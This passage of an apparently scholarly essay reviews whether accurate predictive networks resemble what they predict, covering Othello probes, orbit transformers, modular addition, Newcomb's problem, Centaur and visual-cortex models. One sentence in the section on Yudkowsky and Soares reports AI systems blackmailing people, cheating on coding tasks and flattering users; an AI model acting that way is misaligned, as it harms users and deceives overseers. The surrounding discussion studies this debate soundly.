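The floor is the score achievable from a simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. A well-known claim is that the language model Llama-2 contains a map of the world, because probes can read the coordinates of places from its activations. Predicting the coordinates from counts of short letter sequences in the places' names gives a floor of $R^2 = 0.61$. The probes recovered between 63% and 77% of the gap between this floor and the ceiling, so the claim holds up fairly well. For places within New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the published probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, so they provide no evidence of a map of the city.

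### The Othello network

Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves records where each disc was placed but not which discs changed colour later.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million such lists, all from games of random legal moves. The network received no rules and never saw a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another network, trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four opening moves, predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

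A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty got more than 20% of squares wrong in every layer. A small nonlinear probe reduced the error to 1.7%. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models (2025)* compares this to hearing calls that are nearly always legal moves, then finding the current game laid out in two kinds of seeds. The natural next step would be to swap a seed and listen for a change in the calls. Li and colleagues did the equivalent by editing the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions changed to match the edited board, even when no legal game could have reached it.

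Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed why the linear probe had failed. The network's activations represent discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, so the labels swap at every move. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations then flipped a disc in the network's representation of the board. Measured against the legal moves on the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 0.10 errors with the edit and 2.7 without it.

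The choice of labels also affects whether the network counts as having learned the board. Garg calculated how accurately one could guess each square from who placed each disc, without working out any captures. This baseline is 80% for black and white, and the old linear probe scored only 74%. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%, which is over nine-tenths of the possible improvement. With the black and white labels alone, the linear evidence would have suggested that the network contained little more than a record of who had played where.

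So the network does contain the state of the game, and its predictions depend on it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT (2025)* summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then works out the legal moves from it. But a player changes the board once per move, up to 60 times in a game. The network has no such loop, so it has to rebuild the board from the whole list of moves within eight layers. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that a shortcut takes over when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Even then, the predictions still depend on the board, because editing it changes them.

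Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during a game but reaches only about 7% near the end. When they fed it illegal moves, linear probes could tell whether the square was occupied, whether the move captured nothing, or whether it would have been legal for the other player. They leave open whether these distinctions affect the network's predictions. They also cite an earlier result about a similar network trained on human championship games. That network sometimes accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another, although both openings led to the same board. Replacing even a small share of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. Its training set contained about 140,000 games, far fewer than the set of random games, and covered only the kinds of positions that good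 players reach.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) retrained Othello networks to output the whole board. The networks often got squares wrong, but the incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the true ones. The networks seem to have recovered about as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

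The same paper by Vafa and colleagues contains the best-known evidence against resemblance. They simulated ten million solar systems, recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

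Isaac Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its sun as

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network whose predictions rested on Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to learn to calculate this force. They *fine-tuned* the network, which means that they continued its training on a new task, with the correct forces for 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system. Its answers for the other points were poor.

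They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its answers. For one sample of systems, the program came up with

$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't mention the distance or the other mass. Each of the five samples gave a different formula. When Vafa and colleagues trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

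It is possible that the fine-tuning caused the failure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the experiment but also tried a linear probe that left the network unchanged. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits they obtained these results:

| How they obtained the force | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
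| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The raw positions did much worse than the network, so the network had learned something about force. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow sample, in which the star always had the same mass, had weakened the network's representations of speed and distance.

This is a serious objection to treating the fine-tuned network as evidence about the original one. But an average error of 25% is large for a network that predicts positions almost perfectly, and a probe can't show that the forecasts depend on the force. The original test also measured how the network generalises from a few examples of a new task. Distance is essential to Newton's law, so a network that used the law should not lose information about distance while learning to calculate forces.

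### What makes a network Newtonian

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for training choices that would produce a more Newtonian network. The original experiment had sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training so that the network would learn to cope with its own small errors. With both changes, the network predicted better than networks that used bins, but it still wasn't Newtonian.

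The number of past positions that the network could use, its *context length*, made the difference. These are the $R^2$ values for linear probes:

| Context length | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the network with a short context calculates forces, as Newton did, while the one with a long context fits an ellipse to past positions and extends it, as Johannes Kepler might have. The ellipse-fitting network predicts better because an estimate from many noisy positions is more reliable than an estimate from two. In this experiment, the more accurate network was therefore further from the force law that generated its data.

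The two networks may have more in common than the names suggest. If someone knows the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel, they can work out its velocity. The direction of motion runs along the curve, and the speed $v$ follows from

$$v^2=GM\left(\frac2r-\frac1a\right)$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun and $a$ is half the length of the ellipse. The ellipse and the planet's place on it are therefore another way of writing down its position and velocity, much as the cart's next position could stand in for its speed. Both networks could have a state match with the solar system, and the disagreement would be about steps.

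The steps would matter if something disturbed the planet, such as a passing star that changed its velocity. Two positions recorded after the encounter would show the new motion, but most of a 100-position record would still describe the old ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would handle unfamiliar conditions better in general.

There is also evidence that physical structure can improve forecasts. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) required an orbit network to output each planet's angular momentum as an extra task during training. This made its predictions of positions more accurate, even though the extra output was not used in forecasting. In another experiment, networks predicted a pendulum's swing from two images. One network learned an energy function and used it to calculate the motion. Its error over 400 steps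 was 0.22 radians, against 0.88 for an ordinary network, though it also had the advantage of training on the pendulum's true accelerations. Christou and colleagues warn, however, that a better readout of a physical quantity does not automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

The prediction task can also determine which physical facts a network contains. *What Can Latent World Models Know? (2026)* describes a simulated world in which an object's stiffness barely affects how it moves but strongly affects the peak force when something touches it. Probes could read stiffness more accurately from networks that had to predict touch than from networks that predicted only motion. This is the result we would expect from the formula for the value of an internal fact, since stiffness had almost no value for predicting motion alone.

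### Two ways to add

Networks can also reach the same answers by different steps. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied small networks that add two numbers modulo a fixed number, as when we say that five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. They called one of the procedures they found "Clock" because it places the numbers around a circle. The name refers only to that arrangement, and the networks weren't predicting clocks.

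Take 9 + 5 modulo 12. Each number goes on the circle at 30 degrees times its value, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5. Clock multiplies these values together to add the angles:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta=0\times(-0.87)-(-1)\times0.5=0.5$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta=(-1)\times(-0.87)+0\times0.5=0.87$$

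An angle with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 is 60°, which is the position of 2.

The other procedure, "Pizza", never multiplies the two numbers' values. It takes the average of the two points, which is the midpoint of the straight line between them. For 9 and 5 the midpoint is at (−0.43, −0.25), halfway from the centre to the edge in the direction of 210°. Other pairs that give 2 have their midpoints elsewhere:

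| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° | 1 |
| 11 + 3 | 30° | 0.5 |
| 9 + 5 | 210° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | none | 0 |

Since 30° and 210° are opposite directions, all these midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is on. This doesn't work for 10 and 4, which are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines meet. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. They are also trained on odd moduli such as 59, for which no two numbers are exactly opposite.

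Both kinds of network can get every sum right, but a detailed record of their outputs can reveal which is which. For each possible answer at angle $\gamma$, an ideal Clock network with a single circle gives a score of $\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$. An ideal Pizza network gives

$$\left|\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right|\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$$

The extra factor makes Pizza less confident when the two numbers being added are far apart on the circle. For 9 + 5, its score for the correct answer is half of Clock's. Both models give the same answers, but an observer who also records the scores can tell them apart and see some of the steps.

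Transformers with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock procedure, but with a fairly small design change, which made attention give every position equal weight, they tended to learn Pizza. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of a procedure in parallel. None of the networks added the way a computer does when it prepares the training examples, by adding binary digits and then taking a remainder.

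McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two cases of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, for example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify any number from 0 to 14. If the remainders are 2 and 4, the number is 14. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but each circle still narrows the answer to a group of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups overlap at the correct one. They found this pattern in transformers and in simpler networks, including ones with several layers. Networks that predict pseudo-random numbers combine regularly spaced sets of answers in a similar way.

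That seems to be a real discovery about what these networks share, but it doesn't show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong to distinguish them, since one network multiplies where the other averages.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The difference can be much greater. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a picture by taking the coordinates of a point and outputting its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent, the standard training method, to train the others to draw the same pictures.

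One of the pictures was a skull, and the two networks' versions of it were almost identical. Each unit inside such a network also has a value at every point, so it can be displayed as a picture too. The bred network's units showed symmetrical shapes that gradually built up the skull, while the trained network's units showed a patchwork without obvious organisation. Changing a single connection in the bred network could open or close the mouth without changing the rest of the face, but similar changes in the trained network distorted the skull in ways that did not correspond to separate features.

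The comparison is only limited evidence about whether a predictor resembles the system it predicts, because a drawing of a skull has no mechanism for the network to match. The bred network resembles how a person would describe the picture, as a symmetrical face with a mouth and eyes. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same disorder, but their evidence comes from a few pictures and very small networks.

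### Whether accurate networks agree with each other

Large models may nevertheless become more alike as they improve, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposed. Huh and colleagues gave two networks the same items, used each network's activations to find each item's ten nearest neighbours, and measured the share of neighbours that the two networks had in common. Vision networks that did well on more tasks agreed more with each other. Language networks that predicted text better also agreed more with vision networks when the vision networks received pictures and the language networks received their captions.

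However, the best agreement between vision and language was only about 0.16, which means that fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same. Chance would give 0.01 for a set of about a thousand items. Huh and colleagues asked whether 0.16 was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences left to explain.

Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026 that some measures of similarity between networks rise simply because the networks get larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. In a much narrower setting, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis (2025)* trained seven kinds of language model on Othello moves and found that they recovered the layout of the board. Convergence is easier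 to interpret there because researchers can compare each network with the actual board as well as with the other networks.

Trained networks can resemble each other without resembling the system they predict. If many teams trained networks to predict orbits using long contexts, the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that most of the networks would fit ellipses. These networks would closely resemble each other, but none would need to calculate a force to make its forecasts. Conversely, a Clock network and a Pizza network use different methods to add, and both produce correct sums.

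Agreement between vision and language is harder to dismiss, because pictures and captions come from different sources and have little in common except what they are about. Huh and colleagues propose that what such networks share is how much more often two events $a$ and $b$ occur together than they would by chance:

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This is information about the world, but swapping the two events in the formula does not change it. It connects a falling barometer with a storm without indicating which, if either, causes the other. So even if the hypothesis is correct, the shared model could leave out much of what makes events happen.

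### Choosing a level of description

Many of these disputes depend on how finely people describe the networks. Two networks with the same design and training data will usually differ in their individual connections just because they started from different random values. But a table of all possible sums gives the same final answers as any network that adds correctly. Someone free to choose the level of description after seeing the results can therefore find a match or a mismatch almost anywhere. Garg recommends that researchers state what they are comparing before they look at the probe scores, which would remove some of that freedom.

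Whether a description is good enough also depends on what it is for. An ellipse is enough to predict where an undisturbed planet will be next year, but not what a passing star will do to its orbit. Similarly, the procedure that Clock and Pizza share explains why networks use several circles, but it doesn't predict what would happen if someone removed every circle except the one with twelve numbers on it. Clock would still add 10 and 4 correctly, but Pizza wouldn't.

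## Models of brains and people

Nobody has a complete list of the rules a human brain follows, so researchers can't check a model that predicts people against those rules the way they can check an Othello network against the board. Much of the debate about people has therefore relied on thought experiments, although some measurements now exist.

### One choice between two boxes

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), a blog post about *Newcomb's problem*, Scott Aaronson claims that a perfect predictor of you would be a copy of you. In the problem, a being called the Predictor puts two closed boxes in front of a player, who may open the first or both. The second box contains a thousand dollars. The first contains a million if the Predictor expects the player to open only that one, and nothing otherwise. The Predictor has played hundreds of times and has never been wrong. Some people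 would open only the first box, because everyone who does so leaves with a million dollars. Others would open both, because the money is already in place and the two boxes together always hold a thousand dollars more than the first alone.

Aaronson imagines a player who, while deciding, remembers Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville, and a telling-off about hidden candy bars. The player counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and opens one box because 27 is odd. A Predictor that knew nothing about the camp could not have predicted this. Since the choice could depend on any memory or feeling, Aaronson concludes that anyone who can reliably predict it can predict everything else about the player too, and must be running a copy of the player. Players therefore can't tell whether they are the original or the copy inside the Predictor, and they should open one box.

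But a choice that could depend on anything may in fact depend on very little. Someone who has always trusted the Predictor, and opens one box without a second thought, is easy to predict. A commenter called Wolfgang objected that the Predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied by comparing the task to the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. A method that solved it would also answer many other questions about programs. That is true because the method would have to work for every program. A Predictor that had to be right about every possible player in every possible mood would likewise need to know about anything that could affect the choice, but the one in the story needs to be right only about the players it meets. (The caretaker likewise needed a fuller note only because the plumber's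 price varied.)

Another commenter pointed out that people have limited computing power and can't base a decision on every aspect of their experience. Aaronson then narrowed his claim, saying that the Predictor has to predict the choice and whatever the choice might be sensitive to, so it must contain the player at least at the moment of choosing. That could be much less than a copy of a whole person. Wolfgang later added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the Predictor could check whether a player knew and accepted it.

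In fact the puzzle doesn't need a perfect Predictor. If its forecasts are right with probability $a$, then by the one-boxers' reasoning it pays to open one box when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,a>1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000\,(1-a)$$

which is true for any $a$ above 0.5005. A Predictor that merely asked the player's friends could probably do better than that, and nobody would call it a copy of the player.

Even a Predictor that needs to know about Camp Kirkville needs only the information, and it could use any method to work out that 27 is odd. Aaronson identifies such a Predictor with you by defining "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He compares this to multiplication, since a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. But a slide rule and a schoolchild multiply by different steps. By Aaronson's definition, Block's table of conversations would be Aunt Bertha if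 it perfectly predicted everything she would do. Aaronson may be entitled to use "you" in this way, but we can't infer from his definition what is inside the Predictor.

### An actress in a bar

A language model has to predict many writers rather than one player. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this makes the model less likely to resemble any of those writers. They imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She has to learn them as individuals, but she doesn't get drunk herself. If she did, her thinking would become sloppy and she might confuse one drunk with another, so training that rewarded accurate predictions would keep her sober.

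Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people often predict each other by a kind of imitation. To guess what Alice will do when she is angry, I can let part of myself be angry and see how I would behave. This works because Alice and I have the same basic brain structure. A language model starts without that structure, so it can't use itself as a template. They add that good reasoning about a complicated event usually keeps several possibilities open and doesn't resemble a detailed simulation.

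In Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy, an actress predicts what drunk customers in a bar will say without being drunk herself, so a predictor need not be in the state it predicts. She must still know how drunk each customer is, because that affects what they say, so something in her brain could correspond to each customer's drunkenness. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that parts of her brain may become good at acting drunk, but the analogy doesn't show how closely those parts work like a drunk person's brain.

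Yudkowsky had argued more precisely in 2023 that accurately predicting text can require work the writer never did, because text often gives a result before the things that produced it. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" may have picked two primes and multiplied them, but a model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to find its factors. Copying the writer's steps would not produce those factors, and finding them is far harder than multiplying when the primes are very large.

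He also distinguished predicting an error from making one, but this example is less favourable to him. One reply was that a predictor with limited resources may need the least computation if it runs the process that causes a systematic error. Some children always take the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so for 52 − 38 they write 26. A teacher who has noticed this can predict such a child's answer to any subtraction by following the same faulty rule. The teacher then has a step match with the child for this task, but can still subtract correctly at other times. The economy argument works quite well here, because the rule is so simple that a different method would probably be longer.

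Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that language models would come to think in ways very unlike people, but he asked where their abilities come from in the meantime. We could ask a model to predict how a news story will turn out, or to predict what a person would write while working out the answer step by step. To the extent that the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps people take.

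This is a good reason to expect some of a model's steps to match a person's. A model that writes out a long division digit by digit goes through the same written steps as a person who does so, but those steps are on the page, so they are part of the behaviour the model learned to predict. The network may still work out each digit differently from a person, as the networks that add using the Clock and Pizza algorithms suggest.

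A variant of Sutskever's argument holds that text models the world and a language model models text, so a perfect predictor of text would have to model the world, including the writers. Mappings can be chained like this, but each one may lose information. A timetable models a railway and a program can model the timetable, yet the program need not contain anything about the colour of the trains. A defender of the argument conceded that text leaves open any part of human experience that it doesn't reflect.

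Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on parables instead of experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares had cited AI systems that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users as evidence that such systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all this behaviour is distinctly human. They also argue that training changes a network's connections directly, much as learning changes a brain, so the training data should have a strong and fairly predictable influence on the result.

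Their complaint about evidence is fair, but human-like behaviour can't show whether a human-like mechanism produced it, because a convincing actress would also blackmail and flatter like a person. Evidence from inside a network could be more useful. Suppose a pattern of activity in a language model represents anger. It might only track the anger of whichever character is speaking, like the actress's knowledge of Alice. But if it also makes the network hasty at unrelated tasks, it has some of the effects that anger has in a person.

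### Ten million choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to predict human behaviour across much of experimental psychology. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened to the participant so far. They called the result Centaur.

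Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, such as formulas for how people learn from rewards. These are the average losses per choice:

| What the models had to predict | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
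| A gambling task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

The losses use natural logarithms, so an even guess between two options gives a loss of 0.69. A model that always gave the actual choice a probability of 64% would have a loss of 0.44, and a probability of 57% would give 0.56. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the older models, which researchers usually fit to each participant separately.

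Binz and colleagues also used the activity inside Centaur to predict brain scans. In one dataset, 94 people each made 300 choices in the *two-step task* while in a scanner. In the usual version of this task, a participant picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. The participant then picks one of two aliens, who may give them treasure. A linear map from Centaur's activity predicted activity across the brain better than one from Llama's, and much better than one from a conventional psychological model. In a second dataset, in which people read sentences, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007, and the gain was not statistically significant in any single layer.

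The first result is evidence that Centaur and the brain carry some of the same information, as expected if both track the task. A brain region that responds to treasure will correlate with any network that registers whether the last choice won treasure, even if the two use that information differently. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object on similar grounds to treating the scans as evidence of a shared mechanism.

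Da Pelo and colleagues also compare Centaur with the steps that psychologists think people take in the two-step task. Suppose that a rocket flies to its less common destination and the participant finds treasure there. Someone who repeats whatever worked will pick the same rocket again, but someone who considers where the rockets usually go will pick the other one. People do some of each. Da Pelo and colleagues give Centaur no credit for the second strategy, because its design includes no explicit table of where the rockets go. That seems too quick, since the small transformers of Shai and colleagues acquired beliefs about hidden states through training, without anyone building them in. To find out whether Centaur represents where the rockets go, researchers would have to look for that representation in its activity.

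Da Pelo and colleagues also report that general-purpose language models predicted choices in this task almost as well as Centaur, with losses of 0.54 to 0.58, when given information about the task's rewards. This is weak evidence because they estimated the losses from repeated answers instead of reading the models' probabilities directly, and because the losses of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to the loss from guessing, when they withheld the reward information for the current round.

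Binz and colleagues provide a better example of models with different insides predicting equally well. In one experiment, participants chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. A formula based on this hypothesis predicted the choices less well than Centaur did. Among the choices that only Centaur predicted correctly, Binz and colleagues found that people had sometimes picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They therefore changed the formula to a weighted average of the two strategies. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the new formula scored 71.7 and Centaur 72.5.

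So a one-line formula predicted these choices about as well as Centaur, with its 70 billion parameters. Their similar accuracy doesn't show which of them, if either, uses the process the participants used. But Centaur helped find a mechanism that people might plausibly use, simply because it showed which choices were predictable.

### Running the model on its own

In theory, a perfect predictor of the next choice could also stand in for a person through a whole experiment, because the probability of a complete sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

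$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

An imperfect predictor may not be able to do this. Log loss measures its accuracy only on histories that people produced. Its own choices may lead to other histories, where its forecasts could be much worse.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a gambling task to illustrate the problem. One machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and after 50 rounds the rates swap. Suppose someone picks the first machine for 55 rounds and the second for the remaining 45. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the same rule is used to play the game, it picks the same machine every round.

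When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play, it adapted to the swap less clearly than the original Llama did, and in some runs it never changed machines. Yet Centaur had predicted choices in the same task better than Llama, although those choices came from a simple learning formula rather than from people. In another task, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices well, but its own choices didn't show this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported more favourable results for that task, with people and Centaur earning similar average scores and exploring a similar amount. The two groups looked at different statistics, so both results may be correct.

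Part of Centaur's accuracy seems to come from habits in people's choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) finds that Centaur can beat the psychologists' models even without a description of the task, but does worse than they do on some tasks when the past choices are missing. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, and Centaur still beat the older models on all four. With only the sequence of choices left, it beat them on two. Centaur predicted best with the full text, so it made some use of the other text too.

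In another test, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted the participants' real choices fairly well, which they took as a sign that it doesn't understand instructions. But the record showed a participant who often answered something else, so a good predictor should conclude that this person was ignoring the order. On this interpretation, Centaur behaved like an observer of the participant, as the actress would, and not like the participant.

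Other critics have looked for human limitations in Centaur and not found them. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) similarly objects that nothing in Centaur imposes the most basic limits of human thought, so it behaves in wildly implausible ways in some simple tests.

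People take longer over uncertain choices, and Binz and colleagues found that the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions accounted for people's reaction times better than the uncertainty in Llama's or the older models' predictions did. But Da Pelo and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is calculated from the same probabilities as the predicted choices. It therefore adds no separate evidence about what happens inside Centaur during a choice. The time Centaur itself takes to make a choice depends on the hardware.

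*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general problem. A serious theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur's design doesn't rule these out, and it could probably learn to predict them if the data contained them. Its success with human data is therefore weak evidence about human mechanisms. Orr and colleagues add that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data. That overstates its flexibility, because Binz and colleagues left the original parameters unchanged and trained only new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. That is still about ten per choice, which makes the model very flexible.

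Centaur can still be useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from experiments in which Centaur took the place of the participants. Tests on ten further experiments with real people suggested that theories from simulated data can apply to humans. A model can evidently reproduce enough of a person's behaviour to guide research in some tasks, even if it fails in others.

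### Object recognition and the visual cortex

The photograph-sorting networks that Cao and Yamins cited for the contravariance principle were good at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys. At first, the more accurately a network sorted photographs, the better it predicted activity in the *inferotemporal cortex*, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects.

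That trend did not last. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks and found that the match with neurons was declining as accuracy rose. One network correctly named 74.3% of objects on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and another named 84.9%, but they predicted the neurons equally well. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, put the turning point at about 70% accuracy. At that accuracy, the best networks accounted for roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks accounted for less.

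The likely cause is that the newer networks use different clues. In an online game, people marked the parts of each picture that they thought mattered for recognising the object. Linsley, Feng and Serre compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. As networks approached and passed human accuracy, they relied more on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. The monkeys' neurons, by contrast, responded strongly to faces and objects.

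Linsley and Rodriguez's group then trained six networks to name objects while relying on the same parts of the picture as people. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others. Their training used a more detailed record of human behaviour, but no brain recordings. This supports the view that more detailed evidence about a system's behaviour narrows down what its internals could be, at least in terms of which features it uses.

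*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports a plateau instead of a decline, based on more than 600 networks trained from scratch under controlled conditions. As the networks and their training sets grew, the match with neurons levelled off, while the match with behaviour kept improving. The networks in the other two papers came from many sources and differed in several ways at once, which may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, a closer match in behaviour eventually stopped bringing a closer match with the brain.

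These networks learned to name objects, however, and a network can get better at that without getting better at predicting a brain. It can score higher on ImageNet by telling apart breeds of dog that a monkey has no reason to distinguish, or by using a watermark that people ignore. The elimination argument also depends on the real system passing every test. Linsley, Feng and Serre found four networks that named objects better than people do, so the human brain would fail a test that required that level of accuracy. This can't explain the whole decline, because the decline involved many more networks than those four.

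A direct test of the claim would use networks trained to predict the activity of neurons. Early networks of this kind predicted activity in the cortex less well than networks that had only learned to name objects, perhaps because there were too few recordings to learn from. The approach has worked better in simpler systems. Researchers trained networks from scratch to predict the output cells of a salamander's retina, the light-detecting layer at the back of the eye. They then examined the units inside the networks and found explanations for some puzzling features of the retina, such as how its cells anticipate an object's motion.
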